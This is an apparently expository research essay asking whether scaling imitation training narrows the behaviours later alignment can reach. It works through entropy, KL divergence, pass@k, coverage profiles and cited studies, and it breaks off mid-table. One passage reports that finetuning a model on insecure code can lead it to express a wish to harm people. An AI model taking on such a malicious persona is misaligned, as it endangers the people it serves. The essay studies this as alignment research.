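# Whether scaling imitation data narrows the range of behaviors available for later alignment

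## The argument that imitation at scale could limit alignment

Developers build most current AI systems in two stages. First they train a neural network to imitate a very large collection of examples, such as text for a language model, captioned pictures for an image generator, or recordings of human operators for a robot. Then they adjust the network to behave as they and its users intend. This goal is called alignment, and much of the work toward it happens in the second stage.

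One argument holds that scaling up imitation training can reduce what later alignment is able to achieve. On this view, the more a model imitates, the fewer distinct behaviors it retains. Later alignment mostly selects among behaviors the model already has, so fewer options remain.

### The stages of training

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether their city should close its centre to cars. Suppose also that, of every hundred texts on the question, 60 argue for closure, 39 argue against it, and one sets out both cases and leaves the judgment to the reader. The chatbot's developer wants the answer that sets out both cases.

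A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens so far, and it generates text by repeatedly drawing from those probabilities. Imitation training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the token that came next in the dataset gets a higher probability. The "loss" measures how badly the model predicts. In robotics, the same procedure is called behavioral cloning, and the dataset pairs situations with the actions a human demonstrator took in them. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) treats the two as one method. Both produce a policy, which is a rule that gives each possible output or action a probability in each situation. For the question about cars, the policy can be reduced to three probabilities, one for each kind of answer.

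The model at the end of this stage is called the base model. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives a base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplies the right name, then continues with the governor of Florida and unrelated facts about the calendar. Tülu 3, a model that has been through the second stage, names the president, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. Given the question about cars, a base model would continue it like a newspaper column or forum thread.

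Post-training is everything done to a base model after pretraining, and Lambert divides it into three methods. Supervised finetuning continues the imitation on a smaller set of prompts with good responses. In this case, people would write balanced answers to questions like the one about cars. Preference tuning uses comparisons in which a person or another model picks the better of two answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses those comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, to score answers, and then uses reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more probable. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the language model directly from the comparisons, without a reward model.

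The newest method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answer. It suits mathematics and code. A contested question has no answer key, so RLVR could apply to it only through side conditions that a program can test, such as a length limit. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a complete open example in which the step-by-step reasoning version of the model went through supervised finetuning, DPO and RLVR, in that order, and improved at each stage.

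### Entropy and KL divergence

Two quantities make talk of "narrow" distributions and "small" changes exact. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

H(p) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

The sum is over the possible answers y. The entropy is 1.58 bits when three answers are equally likely, 1.04 bits for the 60–39–1 split, and zero when the model always gives the same answer.

KL divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another:

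D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log₂ [p(y) / q(y)]

If q is the base model with its 60–39–1 split and p is a tuned model that always sets out both cases, the divergence of p from q is log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. If the base model gave the balanced answer once in a million times, the divergence would be 19.9 bits, and if it gave that answer zero probability, the divergence would be infinite. Swapping p and q changes the result, so the divergence is a distance only in a loose sense.

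RLHF normally penalizes the tuned policy for diverging from a reference model, usually the supervised finetuned model. In *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, Lambert (2026) writes the training objective as the expected reward minus β times this divergence, where the constant β sets the strength of the penalty. The rarer an answer was in the reference model, the larger the penalty for making it common.

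### The argument in numbered form

With these terms the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. More imitation training makes the model's distribution over behaviors narrower.
2. Later tuning mostly shifts probability among behaviors that the model already produces.
3. Some of the behavior that alignment requires is among the behavior that imitation training removed.

Therefore the scale of imitation training limits what alignment can reach.

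The first premise is plausible because every dataset is a finite sample. In the simplest setting, which Wagenmaker and colleagues describe, behavioral cloning gives each action a probability equal to the share of times the demonstrator took it in that situation, so an action the demonstrator never took there gets zero. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the equivalent case of a biased coin. If heads comes up with a small probability p and the dataset holds no more than about 1/p flips, there is a substantial chance that it holds no heads, and the model that best fits such data gives heads a probability of zero. Similarly, fifty texts drawn at random from the debate about cars have a 60% chance of including no balanced one.

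A consideration on the other side belongs in the statement of the premise, because it is easy to slide from "better imitation" to "less variety". The standard scaling law for language models, which Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, take as their starting point, writes the loss as a sum of three terms:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. The second term is the loss added by having too small a model, and the third is the loss added by having too little data. Both shrink with scale, but E stays constant because it represents the unpredictability of language itself, since the preceding words rarely determine the next one. A perfect imitator of a divided public would therefore be as divided as that public. Premise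 1 requires a further reason why real training falls short of perfect imitation, such as a small sample, repetition or a selective choice of texts.

Some people who build these systems accept Premise 2. Lambert calls it the elicitation theory of post-training, in which the base model sets an upper limit and post-training has so far served to reach it. Lambert leaves open whether much larger reinforcement learning runs teach new abilities or only draw out more of the existing ones. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from Anthropic, makes the related proposal that a language model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant.

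Imitation at scale could also limit alignment because reinforcement learning can reward only what the model produces. Training will soon find and reinforce a balanced answer that turns up once in a hundred draws, but if the answer turns up once in a million, a run of 100,000 draws has only about a one-in-ten chance of producing it at all. Cha and Cho (2025) call this the sampling trap in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*. They also describe a learning trap, in which the KL penalty discourages the missing behavior even when it does appear and earns a high reward. Their paper is the closest published work to this argument, though its subject is distillation, the training of a small model to copy a large one. They argue that copying drops the rarer behaviors, and they recommend aligning the large model before copying it.

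The third premise connects a statistical fact to a concern about alignment. It requires that the lost behavior matter, as the balanced answer does here, and that imitation removed it. A model that can no longer write in archaic spelling has become narrower, but that loss is not a concern. If no text in the dataset ever set out both cases, the balanced answer is missing because of the data rather than scale.

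The argument also depends on the word "mostly" in premise 2. Someone can write two hundred balanced answers and finetune a model on them, which puts the behavior into the model directly. The argument is therefore strongest for behavior that people can recognize but cannot easily demonstrate. If "mostly" does not mean "only", the premises support the conclusion that scale makes some alignment goals harder to achieve, but not that it makes them impossible.

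### Four things that scaling can mean

Premise 1 speaks of "more" imitation, and the conclusion speaks of "scale". Developers can scale up imitation training in four ways:

- with more distinct data, that is, more examples the model has not yet seen;
- with more passes over the same data (each full pass is an epoch);
- with a larger model, one that has more parameters;
- with more narrowly selected data, chosen for quality or topic.

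The argument fails if premise 1 holds for one of these and the conclusion is about another, even if each premise is true in its own sense.

A toy learner shows how far the first two can diverge. It starts with a count of 0.1 for each of the three answers, adds one to an answer's count for every text that gives it, and sets its probabilities in proportion to the counts. It counts a repeated text the same as a new one. The learner stands in for a network that starts by giving the answers equal probability and moves toward the proportions of its training data as training continues. It first reads 50 texts, 30 for closure, 20 against and none balanced. Its reading is then extended to 500 texts in total, either by adding new texts that bring the totals to the true proportions (300 for, 195 against and 5 balanced) or by going through the first 50 ten times.

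| Training material | Argues for | Argues against | Sets out both cases | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 distinct texts, one pass | 59.8% | 40.0% | 0.20% | 0.99 bits |
| 500 distinct texts, one pass | 60.0% | 39.0% | 1.02% | 1.04 bits |
| The same 50 texts, ten passes | 60.0% | 40.0% | 0.02% | 0.97 bits |

Both larger runs use the same amount of text, counting repeats. Compared with its probability after the first 50 texts, the balanced answer becomes five times as likely with new texts and a tenth as likely with repetition. Entropy differs little between the two runs because a rare answer contributes little to it. A measure of overall variety can therefore stay almost level while a behavior the developer cares about disappears.

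Something similar happens in real training. In *Beyond Validation Loss*, Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026) trained robot policies on a fixed set of 200 demonstrations per task, for tasks such as clearing away a mug. With more passes over the same data, a policy's average success rate could keep rising while it stopped succeeding from difficult starting positions where it had occasionally succeeded before.

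A larger network can represent patterns that a smaller one cannot, as the term A/N^α expresses. But Lovelace and colleagues also find that larger models overfit repeated data faster, meaning that they fit the training examples at the expense of new ones. They add a penalty to the law, in its simplest form proportional to the number of repeat passes times N/U, where U is the number of distinct tokens. For 500 million distinct tokens and a fixed amount of computation, the unamended law predicts the best results from a model with 700 million parameters and ten passes, while the full version of the amended law predicts them from 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. Either run would count as "scaling up", but the larger model predicted new text better in a direct test.

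Whether a trend appears can depend on what is held fixed. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) separately varied model size, the number of distinct tokens and the number of passes over the text. With a fixed body of text, the number of passes that gave the lowest loss fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. When the amount of distinct text grew with the model, the best number of passes barely changed. These results measure prediction error, so they don't show how varied the models' answers were.

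The effect of selection is harder to classify because it depends on what the filter favors. A filter that selects for confident opinion pieces would reduce the share of balanced answers about cars, while one that selects for encyclopedias would increase it. Either would leave the dataset more uniform than the debate it came from. In practice, the four kinds of scaling happen together. Ettinger and colleagues collected a pool of about 9 trillion tokens, drew a training mix of about 6 trillion from it, and trained models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. They also repeated better text more often. One of their example schedules discards the lowest-rated 40% of documents and uses the top 5% seven times. Comparing a model made this way with a smaller predecessor cannot show which of the four changes caused a loss of variety.

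### A rival route, and why the answer matters either way

Training heavily on imitation data could also limit alignment by making a model harder to change, even if the model keeps its whole range of behaviors. A given amount of tuning might then change it less or do more damage along the way. Wagenmaker and colleagues point to work on language models in which lower pretraining loss went with worse results after finetuning, because the models had become overconfident. A model that is hard to change might still give the balanced answer about cars once in a hundred times, and premises 1 and 3 could both be false. Evidence of this rigidity is therefore not evidence that the model's range of behaviors has narrowed. The remedies also differ, since more varied data would do little for a model that was trained for too long.

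A narrower range of behaviors is not necessarily bad, since the range can include harmful ones. The characters that Marks and colleagues describe include malicious ones, which they use to explain a known side effect of finetuning, where a model trained to write insecure code can begin to express a wish to harm people. In their interpretation, the finetuning made a malicious character more likely, and the model could draw on that character because it had learned it in pretraining.

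*Alignment Pretraining*, a 2026 study that varied only the AI-related text in the pretraining of 6.9-billion-parameter models, calls this stock of tendencies the "alignment prior", meaning the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviors that a base model draws from when it plays a given character. Bad training or a hostile user would have less to bring out in a model that had lost the misaligned part of that distribution. Premises 1 and 2 apply to good and bad behavior alike, so if "forbids" replaced "requires" in premise 3, the same reasoning would conclude that scale makes a model safer.

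## What it means for a behavior to be available

Premise 2 is about behaviors that a model already produces, and premise 3 is about behaviors that imitation training removed. Both assume a boundary between what a model can and cannot produce. For a language model, that boundary depends on how many attempts someone is willing to make.

### Support and effective support

The support of a distribution is the set of outputs with probability above zero. At each step a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Since e raised to any finite score is positive, no token gets a probability of exactly zero. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash* that every finite text therefore has a probability above zero too. The support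 of every language model includes the balanced answer about cars and every string of gibberish. In this strict sense imitation training never removes a behavior, but that gives a developer little help in finding it.

A response's probability can become exactly zero when a developer restricts sampling. A common setting, top-p, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to p and discards the rest. If the choice among the three answers about cars depended on a single token, a top-p of 0.95 would keep only the answers for and against closure, which together have 99% of the probability. The balanced answer would never appear, even though the model had not changed.

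The number of samples needed to produce a behavior is a more useful measure of its availability. A behavior with probability q per attempt takes 1/q attempts on average to appear once. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) defines effective support by whether successful outputs are likely enough to appear within a feasible number of samples. It combines this criterion with a test of component skills to distinguish three regimes of post-training. Effective support depends on the sampling settings and the budget as well as the model. An answer with a one-in-a-million chance per draw would probably not appear in 100,000 draws, but it is within effective support when the budget is ten million.

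Sampling also cannot establish that a probability is zero. Wu, Xuan and colleagues calculate that after 8,192 attempts without a success, one can be 95% confident that the success rate is below 0.037%, or about one in 2,700. A million further attempts could still produce more than 300 successes.

### Modes, diversity and coverage

A mode is a cluster of similar outputs that holds a noticeable share of the probability. The 60–39–1 split has two modes, one on each side of the debate. The balanced answer is too rare to be a mode, but it is within the effective support for anyone who can draw a few hundred answers.

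Diversity is the degree to which outputs differ from one another, and it depends on which differences count. A model might argue for closing the city centre in ten thousand different wordings without ever varying its position. Wu, Xuan and colleagues measured a similar split in ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had been through a long run of RLVR. They drew 32 answers per question on five mathematics benchmarks, both from ProRL and from the model it started as. After the training, the average entropy of the next-token distribution was higher (0.52 against 0.44, in natural-log units), while the entropy of the final answers was lower (0.66 against 1.30). ProRL had become less predictable word by word but more predictable in its final answers, so a study that reported only one of these measures would have misled readers about the other.

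Coverage is how much probability a model gives to the good outputs that later training would need to find. Unlike entropy, it depends on a judgment about which outputs are good. If the good answer to a question about cars is a balanced one, a model that always gives both sides has zero entropy and complete coverage, while a model that splits evenly between for and against has one bit of entropy and no coverage. Entropy and coverage can also move in opposite directions during training. Raising the share of right answers from 10% to 50% improves coverage and raises the entropy of right versus wrong from 0.47 bits to 1 bit. Raising it further to 90% improves coverage again but lowers the entropy back to 0.47 bits. Robotics researchers apply coverage to single actions, asking whether a policy gives enough probability to each action the demonstrator might take.

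### Pass@k

When a program can check answers, researchers usually measure effective support with pass@k. Suppose that one attempt at a task succeeds with probability q. It fails with probability 1 − q, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − q)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − q)^k, and pass@k averages this over the tasks:

pass@k = average over tasks of [1 − (1 − q)^k]

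For a rare success, the chance is about k times q while k is small, and it reaches about 63% when k equals 1/q. (For a robot, one attempt is a complete run in which the policy reacts to the results of its own actions.)

Suppose two policies are tested on the same 100 tasks. Policy A succeeds 90% of the time on 60 of them and 1% of the time on the other 40. Policy B succeeds 95% of the time on the same 60 and never on the other 40.

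| Attempts per task (k) | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.544 | 0.570 |
| 2 | 0.602 | 0.599 |
| 10 | 0.638 | 0.600 |
| 100 | 0.854 | 0.600 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.600 |

B is better for a user who gets one answer, but A is better for a developer who plans further reinforcement learning, because A sometimes succeeds on the 40 tasks where B produces nothing that training can reward. If B were the result of tuning A, the change would be distribution sharpening, in which pass@1 rises and pass@k falls at large k.

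No softmax model has a success rate of exactly zero on a task that some text would solve, so "never" in B's description means a very small success rate. If B succeeded once in a million attempts on each of the 40 hard tasks, its pass@100 would still round to 0.600, and its pass@1,000,000 would be 0.853, almost the same as A's pass@100.

Pass@k is a weighted average, over thresholds τ from 0 to 1, of the share of tasks with a success rate of at least τ. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) calls this share Cover@τ. The weights come from writing a task's chance of at least one success in k attempts, 1 − (1 − q)^k, as the integral of k(1 − τ)^(k−1) from τ = 0 to q. A larger k shifts weight toward low thresholds: at k = 1 all thresholds count equally, and at k = 100 half the weight falls on thresholds below 0.7%. As k grows without limit, pass@k approaches the share of tasks with any chance of success. For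 a softmax model that share is trivially 100%, because softmax gives every output a nonzero probability.

In practice nobody knows q. Researchers draw n answers, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that k answers picked at random from the n include at least one of the c:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Two successes in 1,000 attempts give an estimated pass@100 of 0.19 for that task.

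A related measure averages the waiting time instead. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, define response coverage as the average over prompts of 1/q, where q is the probability of a best possible answer. Response coverage is 40.7 attempts for policy A and infinite for policy B. They also show that the average probability that all N attempts at a task fail is at most response coverage divided by N. For A with 100 attempts, this limit is 41%, and the actual failure rate is 15%. The average waiting time is much more sensitive than pass@k to nearly impossible tasks. If B succeeded on its hard tasks once in a million attempts, its average wait would be 400,000 attempts.

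### Where pass@k misleads

Lucky guesses inflate pass@k. On a multiple-choice question with four options, ten random guesses include the right answer 94% of the time, which is why *INFUSER* (2026) leaves pure multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k comparison. Answers on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniformly random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe, 2025) reports such guesses in a real model. When the number of samples per problem rose from 1,024 to 13,312, the model reached correct final answers on problems it had failed before, but GPT-5 checked the reasoning behind those answers and found none of it valid.

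One remedy is to count an attempt only if its reasoning is also correct. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) does this with a measure called CoT-Pass@K, after manual inspection showed that a base model frequently reached right answers through flawed reasoning. Another remedy is to keep k small, and *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at 32. A small k leaves less room for lucky guesses, but it also misses the rare behaviors that matter to the argument about imitation. A behavior that occurs once in 10,000 attempts on average has about a 0.3% chance of appearing in 32.

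Pass@k also depends on the sampling temperature, a number that divides the token scores before the softmax. Lowering the temperature concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, and raising it spreads probability more evenly. If the three answers about cars were three tokens, a temperature of 0.6 would cut the balanced answer from 1% to 0.07%, and a temperature of 1.5 would raise it to 3.6%. At temperature zero the model always picks the most likely token, so it solves a given question either every time or never.

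Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe tested the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. It solved 60% of them with 1,024 samples at a temperature of 0.6, and 73% when they pooled samples from temperatures between 0 and 1.2. The larger number of samples does not seem to explain the gain, since 13,312 samples at a single temperature added no validly solved problems. But some of the gain may be luck. The model solved one problem twice in 1,024 attempts at a temperature of 0.7 and never at 0.9, but even if its success rate were the same at both temperatures, all 1,024 attempts would fail about 14% of the time.

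A larger measurement suggests the effect is modest. In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) drew about 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, for four models. The best possible mixture of temperatures beat any fixed temperature by about 10% at some values of k, but most of that advantage disappeared when they chose a single temperature to suit each k. Measuring pass@k at one fixed temperature can therefore understate what a model can reach, mainly when that temperature was chosen for a different number of attempts.

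Pass@k has two further limits that matter for alignment. First, as *LUMOS* (2026) notes, it ignores diversity among correct solutions, so a model that repeats one correct proof scores as well as a model that finds a hundred different ones. Second, it needs a reliable checker, and contested questions don't have one. Suppose a second model judges whether each answer about cars is balanced, and wrongly approves 1% of one-sided answers. A policy that never gives a balanced answer would then have a 63% chance of appearing to succeed at least once in 100 attempts.

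### The coverage profile

Pass@k presupposes a set of tasks, and pretraining has none in particular. Chen and colleagues instead compare a trained model with the source of its training data. Let π_D(y|x) be the probability that the source gives answer y to prompt x, and let π̂(y|x) be the probability that the trained model gives it. Their coverage profile is

Cov_N = P[ π_D(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N ]

where the prompts and answers come from the source. It is the share of the source's answers that the model makes at least N times rarer than the source does. Low values are good.

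The toy learner that went through the same fifty texts ten times gave the balanced answer a probability of 0.02%, fifty times lower than its 1% share of the public debate. Its Cov_N is 1% for every N up to 50 and zero for any N appreciably larger.

KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this ratio, while the coverage profile measures how often that logarithm reaches log N. The average can be small even when the ratio is large for a rare answer. The toy learner's divergence is 0.042 bits. A second model that split its answers 45–54–1 would predict worse, with a divergence of 0.066 bits, but its Cov_2 would be zero. A developer who wanted to reinforce the balanced answer should therefore start from the second model.

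A small divergence does limit the coverage profile. With natural logarithms, Chen and colleagues prove that

Cov_N ≤ KL / (log N − 1 + 1/N)

For the toy learner at N = 50, the right-hand side and the true value are both 1.0%, and they show that the formula can hardly be improved in the worst case. But the formula becomes useless for long answers, because divergence adds up over tokens. If a model has a divergence of 0.01 per token, its divergence over a thousand tokens is 10, and the formula guarantees a Cov_N of 10% only when N is about 10^44.

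### Why best-of-N sampling needs coverage

Best-of-N sampling draws N answers from a model, scores each one and returns the best. With a reliable checker, the success rate is pass@N. Chen and colleagues show that good coverage is sufficient for the method to work and, in a worst-case sense, necessary.

For sufficiency, take a reference policy that does the task well and calculate the coverage profile against that policy instead of the data source. If Cov_M is at most one half and N is at least 2M·log(1/ε), then best-of-N falls short of the reference policy's average reward by at most Cov_M + ε. The reasoning is short for a single question that the reference policy always answers correctly:

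1. Set aside the answers that the model makes at least M times rarer. The others hold at least half of the reference policy's probability.
2. The model gives each of those others more than 1/M of the probability that the reference policy gives it, so one draw produces one of them with a probability of at least 1/(2M).
3. All N draws therefore miss with a probability of at most e^(−N/2M), which is no more than ε.

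With M = 50 and ε = 1%, this takes 461 draws.

To see why good coverage is necessary, suppose a task rewards only the answers that the model gives at least 2N times less often than the reference policy does. The reference policy gives such an answer with probability Cov_2N. The model gives one with probability at most Cov_2N/2N per draw, so N draws succeed with probability at most half of Cov_2N. Best-of-N therefore falls short of the reference policy by at least half of Cov_2N. This proves that a model with poor coverage will do worse than the reference policy on some task, but it may still do well on a particular task if it has other good answers. Chen and colleagues also define a looser version of coverage for tasks where only the final answer counts, not the reasoning.

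### Why likelihood training tends to protect coverage

Next-token prediction is a form of maximum likelihood training, which selects the model that gives the training examples the highest total log probability. If a model makes a training example N times rarer than the source does, its score on that example is log N lower than the source's. Chen and colleagues assume that the source is among the models that training could select, so the selected model must score at least as well as the source on the training data. It can make up for the examples it makes too rare only by overfitting others. Because Chen and colleagues can bound how much it gains from overfitting, they can also bound how many examples it makes much too rare.

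Their main theorem turns this into a limit on Cov_N for N of 8 or more. Up to constant factors, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

Cov_N ≤ (1/log N) · [log K(ε)/n + ε] + [log K(c·log N) + log(1/δ)]/n

Here n is the number of independent training examples, and c is a small constant. K(α) is the number of models needed to approximate every member of the class of possible models to within α in log probability, so it measures how rich the class is. ε is a small number chosen to give the best result. The first term falls as N grows, and the second covers answers that the model couldn't learn because the data were too sparse.

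Neither term directly includes answer length, which distinguishes coverage from KL divergence. Chen and colleagues illustrated the difference by training small transformers to find paths through graphs. In the training data, 94% of the graphs had a single valid path, and most of the rest followed a rule too hard to learn from the available data. As paths grew from 8 to 24 intermediate steps, the final divergence grew in proportion but the coverage profile stayed the same, because the unlearnable graphs added divergence with every step while remaining a fixed share of the data.

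Under the theorem, more distinct examples increase n and so improve the guarantee, contrary to premise 1. More passes over the same examples do not change n. A larger model may have a richer class, which weakens the guarantee unless the data grow too.

However, the guarantee is about the source's answers as a whole, so a model can meet it and still miss one rare behavior. When the data in the coin-flip case contain no heads, the KL divergence is infinite, but the coverage profile is only p, the true probability of heads, because the model misses nothing else. Chen and colleagues show that the coverage profile is small whether the dataset is large or small relative to 1/p. If it holds many more than 1/p flips, the model almost certainly gives heads at least half their true probability, and Cov_2 is zero. If it holds fewer, p itself is at most on the order of 1/n. This is reassuring for someone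 who cares about typical outcomes. But if heads are the balanced answers about cars, the model can lose all of them with a coverage profile of only 1%.

### When prediction improves and coverage worsens

In another experiment on graphs, Chen and colleagues showed that further training can improve prediction while reducing coverage. Each graph had eight layers of four nodes between its start and its goal. Two layers had two usable nodes each and the others had one, which made four valid paths. The researchers pretrained a small transformer on three classes of such graphs, then finetuned it on two. In 90% of the finetuning examples, the demonstrated path went through an even-numbered node at forks in even layers and an odd-numbered node at forks in odd layers. The other 10% followed the opposite rule. A calculation on half of the graph's nodes would have shown which rule applied, but the model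 could not learn that calculation.

The KL divergence fell throughout finetuning. The coverage profile improved until about halfway, when the model handled both classes equally well, and then deteriorated as the model got worse at the less common one. For large N, the coverage profile predicted pass@N across checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) better than KL divergence did.

As a simplified example, suppose the model cannot tell the classes apart and follows each rule half the time. Its divergence is 1 bit, and its Cov_5 is zero because each demonstrated path is half as likely under the model as under the source. If the model instead follows the more common rule 90% of the time, its divergence drops to 0.47 bits, but its Cov_5 rises to 10%. Paths of the less common kind are now one-tenth as likely under the model as under the source.

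The finetuning drew fresh examples for every batch, so repeated examples did not cause the drop in coverage. Coverage can worsen even with unlimited distinct data when a model cannot learn what separates a common behavior from a rare one. The experiment shows this effect on an artificial task designed to produce it, and does not indicate how often it happens in large language models.

Chen and colleagues propose choosing among checkpoints by a tournament instead of by prediction loss. Each checkpoint is compared with every other by counting the held-out examples to which the other gives at least N times as much probability. The tournament selects the checkpoint whose highest count is lowest. In the graph experiment, this picked checkpoints with better pass@N than selecting by lowest divergence did. In simplified linear models trained in one pass with ordinary gradient updates, coverage could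 worsen as answers got longer. Rescaling each update according to its size removed that dependence on length. Updating the model after each token, both in training and while it generates an answer, also removed it.

### What the theory assumes

The theory treats training data as pairs of prompts and responses, while pretraining uses running text, and it assumes that the prompts come from the same distribution before and after tuning. It also assumes that the source is among the possible models, which matters more. Chen and colleagues construct a case where this assumption fails, with two candidate models, one close to the source everywhere and the other with a gap in its coverage. Maximum likelihood picks the second at least a quarter of the time, however large the dataset.

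The proofs about best-of-N also do not apply to reinforcement learning, where the sampling distribution changes during training. Huang and colleagues study REINFORCE, a basic method that makes sampled answers more probable in proportion to their reward. They prove that even when the starting model needs at most six attempts on average to produce the best answer, REINFORCE can drive that answer's probability almost to zero while the average reward rises. A penalty for diverging from the base model does not prevent this. Good coverage at the start therefore does not guarantee that plain reinforcement learning will find the best answer quickly.

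The most important assumption is that the data contain the wanted behavior with a probability that is not too small. Chen and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, and they prove a rule for chaining coverage profiles that shows why it matters. If the source answers correctly 10% of the time, an error of ε in covering the source can become an error of 10ε on the task. The balanced answer makes up only 1% of the texts, so the factor is 100. A Cov_N of 0.1% could then eliminate 10% of the successes, and a Cov_N of 1% could eliminate all of them. A developer also can't measure Cov_N on a real corpus, because nobody knows the probability with which the source would have produced a given text, except in distillation, where the source is another model whose probabilities are available.

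## Whether language models grow less varied with scale

Premise 1 is easiest to test on base language models, since no later tuning has changed them. If the premise holds, a base model that is larger or trained on more text should produce a narrower range of continuations than people write.

### What log loss rewards

Next-token training minimizes log loss, the average of −log₂ q(y) over the texts y in the data, where q(y) is the probability the model gives to y. If the texts come from a distribution p, that average splits into two parts:

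log loss = H(p) + D(p‖q)

The first part is the entropy of the texts, which corresponds to the constant E in the scaling law. The second is the KL divergence of the data from the model, so a model scores best when it matches the data exactly.

On the question about cars, that model scores 1.04 bits. A model that exaggerates the majority, giving 90% to closure, 9.9% to answers against it and 0.1% to balanced ones, scores 1.49 bits. A model that keeps the three answers in proportion but spends a tenth of its probability on gibberish scores 1.19 bits. Log loss penalizes giving too little probability to what people commonly write much more than giving some to things nobody writes, so it somewhat favors imperfect imitators that err toward too much spread. As the toy learner showed, this is only weak protection against losing rare answers, because they contribute little to the average.

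The same reasoning extends from wording to meaning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) predicts that a base model's probabilities over the meanings of its answers will match how often those answers are right. If the model consistently gave one meaning too much probability, a simple correction would lower its loss, and training should make that correction. This holds only if the model can predict from the question alone which meanings it is likely to produce. The prediction does not extend to reinforcement learning, which optimizes something other than log loss.

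### Long texts have too much entropy

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, tested whether real models have the right amount of spread. They compared a model's entropy, which is the average of −log q over texts the model generates, with its log loss, which is the same average over texts people wrote. A model is entropy calibrated when the two are equal, as they are for a perfect imitator. Log loss is never lower than the entropy of human text, so a model whose entropy exceeds its log loss is also less predictable than human writers.

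The researchers gave base models the first 128 tokens of a Wikipedia passage, a story or a programming solution. Each model then generated up to 1,024 tokens, sampled without excluding unlikely ones. The models came from four families (Qwen2.5, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia) and had between 410 million and 72 billion parameters. Their entropy per token was well above their log loss on the human texts. The difference grew as the text went on, while the log loss stayed level or fell slightly.

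Larger models were slightly better calibrated on prose and much better calibrated on code. Cao and colleagues fitted calibration error as a power of model size and found an exponent of about −0.05 for the two kinds of prose, so a model ten times larger has about 11% less error. For code the exponent was about −0.3, so the same increase in size roughly halves the error.

Their explanation is that rare tokens lead a model into unfamiliar contexts. During training a model always continues human text, but during generation it continues its own. If it produces a token it has hardly ever seen, its next choices become less predictable. In a simplified version, a learner stores the counts of m training tokens and "derails" permanently once it generates a token it saw only once. If the frequency of the i-th most common token is proportional to 1/i^α, the chance of derailing at each step is proportional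 to m^(1/α − 1). For code, α is about 1.5, and ten times as much data cuts that chance by more than half. For the stories, α is 1.11 and the cut is only a fifth, because a larger sample of prose keeps turning up new rare words.

The predicted exponents are close to the measured ones, but the theory predicts the effect of more data, while the experiments vary model size. Comparing them assumes that data and model size grow together. They do not in Pythia, where models of every size were trained on the same corpus. Pythia therefore better isolates the effect of size, and its exponent for prose is about zero.

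These results don't look like narrowing, but the extra entropy isn't useful variety. The highest-entropy samples from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model were incoherent, and one was a string of broken code and symbols. The lowest-entropy samples were repetitive or copied from the training data, and one reproduced an article about an episode of *The Office* almost word for word.

People who want coherent text therefore cut off unlikely tokens or lower the temperature, which raises log loss on human text and so reduces coverage. The temperature that corrects entropy is similar for small and large models, so scale does little to reduce this loss of coverage. Cao and colleagues prove that a model could avoid the loss by adjusting each token's probability according to the expected entropy of the text that would follow, but their procedure is impractical. Instruction tuning also lowers entropy and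 raises log loss, and it leaves the largest Qwen2.5 models with too little entropy.

### Short continuations have too little variety

In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, Wu and Farnia (2026) found what looks like the opposite. They used models with public training corpora, so they could compare a model's continuations of a given opening with those in its training text.

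A corpus usually has only one continuation for each opening, so the alternatives cannot be counted directly. Wu and Farnia instead pooled 20,000 pairs of openings and continuations. They used an embedding model to turn each text into a vector and built a matrix of the similarities between vectors. They then computed the entropy of the matrix's eigenvalues, which near-duplicates increase by almost nothing, and subtracted the entropy that came from the openings alone. The exponential of the result is an effective number of distinguishable outputs. This number rises with the number of pairs (for one corpus, from 221 with 10,000 pairs to 339 with 20,000), so it is useful only for comparing samples of equal size.

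In the main experiment, the openings were three tokens long and the continuations were two. In the table, "plain sampling" means drawing from the model's full distribution, and "greedy" means always taking the most likely token.

| Model | Training text | Plain sampling | Shortfall, plain | Shortfall, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 339 | 297 | 12.2% | 35.4% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 339 | 298 | 12.0% | 33.0% |
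| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 260 | 239 | 8.3% | 31.0% |
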